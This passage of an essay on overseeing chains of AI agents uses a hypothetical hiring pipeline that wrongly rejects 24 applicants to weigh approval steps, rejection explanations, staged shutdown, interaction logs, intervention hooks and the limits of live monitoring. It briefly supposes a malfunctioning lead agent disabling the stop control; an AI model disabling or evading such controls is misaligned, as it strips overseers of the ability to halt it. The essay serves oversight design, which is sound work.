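IMDA's advice on approvals would have given the recruiter a chance to help Amina. IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and it counts sending communications as irreversible, so the rejection e-mails would have needed the recruiter's approval. If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA's default is to refuse it, so the e-mails would have been held.

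Recruitment checks usually happen at a different point. X0PA, a recruitment software company in another of IMDA's case studies, has people decide at shortlisting and final selection. It shows them the reasons for each ranking and trains them to expect certain errors, such as agents misunderstanding unusual careers. That training could help a recruiter who opened Amina's file. But a recruiter reviewing a shortlist naturally looks at the people on it, and the misread CVs are among those the agents have removed.

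An approval step for 144 rejections could easily become a single click. Like Mitchell and colleagues, IMDA suggests tracking how long people take and how often they overrule the agents. If the recruiter approves all 144 in five minutes, she has spent about two seconds on each and can't have read them. How often she overrules the agents is harder to interpret. If she changes 1% of the decisions, she might be careless or the agents might nearly always be right, so the company would have to check some of the files independently.

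Applicants could do some of the checking. As the Singapore AI Safety Institute notes, Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision. If Amina read in her rejection that her last bookkeeping job had ended in 2016, she would see the mistake immediately. The employer could send reasons to everyone it plans to reject and let them reply before the decision becomes final. Some wouldn't reply, and a few might lie, but each applicant knows her own career better than the recruiter does and has only one file to check.

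Once the company discovers the fault, it needs to be able to restrict the agents and undo their actions, as well as shut them down. The companion report describes systems that respond in stages, first slowing an agent down, then cutting off its access to sensitive resources, and shutting it down only in critical cases. It also describes ways to group an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. The recruiter could then restore all 24 applicants at once and restart the chain from their corrected tables. The stop control has to be outside the agents' reach, so that a malfunctioning lead agent can't disable it.

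These measures are for agents that malfunction or are misused or compromised. The companion report does not cover agents that work as their engineers intended but pursue the wrong goal. If the company had told its agents to prefer people who would accept a low salary, every check in the chain could succeed and the ranking could still be unfair.

### Watching the links between agents

In *Coordination transparency* (AI & Society, 2026), Jeremiah Bohr argues that rules designed for human decisions fail when the outcome comes from coordination among machines. He thinks better interfaces for central human control are the wrong remedy because they create a "governance illusion", in which someone appears to be in control but the agents coordinate beyond the reach of effective intervention. He would aim oversight at the exchanges between agents, using logs of their interactions, live monitoring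 of how they coordinate, "intervention hooks" where someone can step in, and "boundary conditions" that restrict the coordination.

In the hiring chain, for example, a log could preserve the table the CV agent passed to the experience agent. A hook could let someone pause the chain between the two agents. A boundary condition could forbid the experience agent from rejecting anyone because of a date the CV agent had to guess.

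Live monitoring would be less reliable. The error raised the number of applicants the experience agent rejected from 120 of 400 (30%) to 144 (36%), which would probably not alarm anybody. A monitor that separated the CVs with open dates would show that the agent had rejected all 24 of them, but somebody would first have to think of doing that.

The seller's overnight loss and Xia and colleagues' price example support Bohr's emphasis on links. But Amina's rejection began with one agent's ordinary mistake, which a supplier could have found by testing that agent alone on a few CVs with open dates. Rules about links should therefore add to the rules for individual systems. A company can use all three kinds of control that *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes: those within an agent's own system, those in the protocol through which agents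 communicate, and those in the user's interface.

*The Two Boundaries* (2026) offers an objection to relying on records of coordination: "Observation is not governance." A monitor can detect some violations after they happen, but it can prevent them only if it has the authority and means to block an action. The record may also be incomplete, because the logging system can miss events or fail to keep up when the agents change. Even when a warning arrives in time, people may fail to act on it, as happened with the e-mails about Knight Capital's router.

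Bohr's proposal partly meets this objection, since a hook is a means of blocking. But someone must have the authority to use the hook, and this is harder to arrange when agency is spread across many machines and companies. Suppose the monitor reports the 24 rejections at 6:05 p.m., a minute before the e-mails are due to go out. The e-mails go out even though all three people responsible can see the problem, because the recruiter has gone home, the product manager isn't sure she may interrupt hiring, and the vendor will pause its software only if the employer asks.

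The company could prevent this by deciding in advance that the e-mails wait until the recruiter releases them, that the product manager may pause the chain without asking permission, and that the vendor must obey either of them within minutes. The first rule works even if nobody is watching, so it should be built into the software. The other two need names, telephone numbers and a clause in the vendor's contract.
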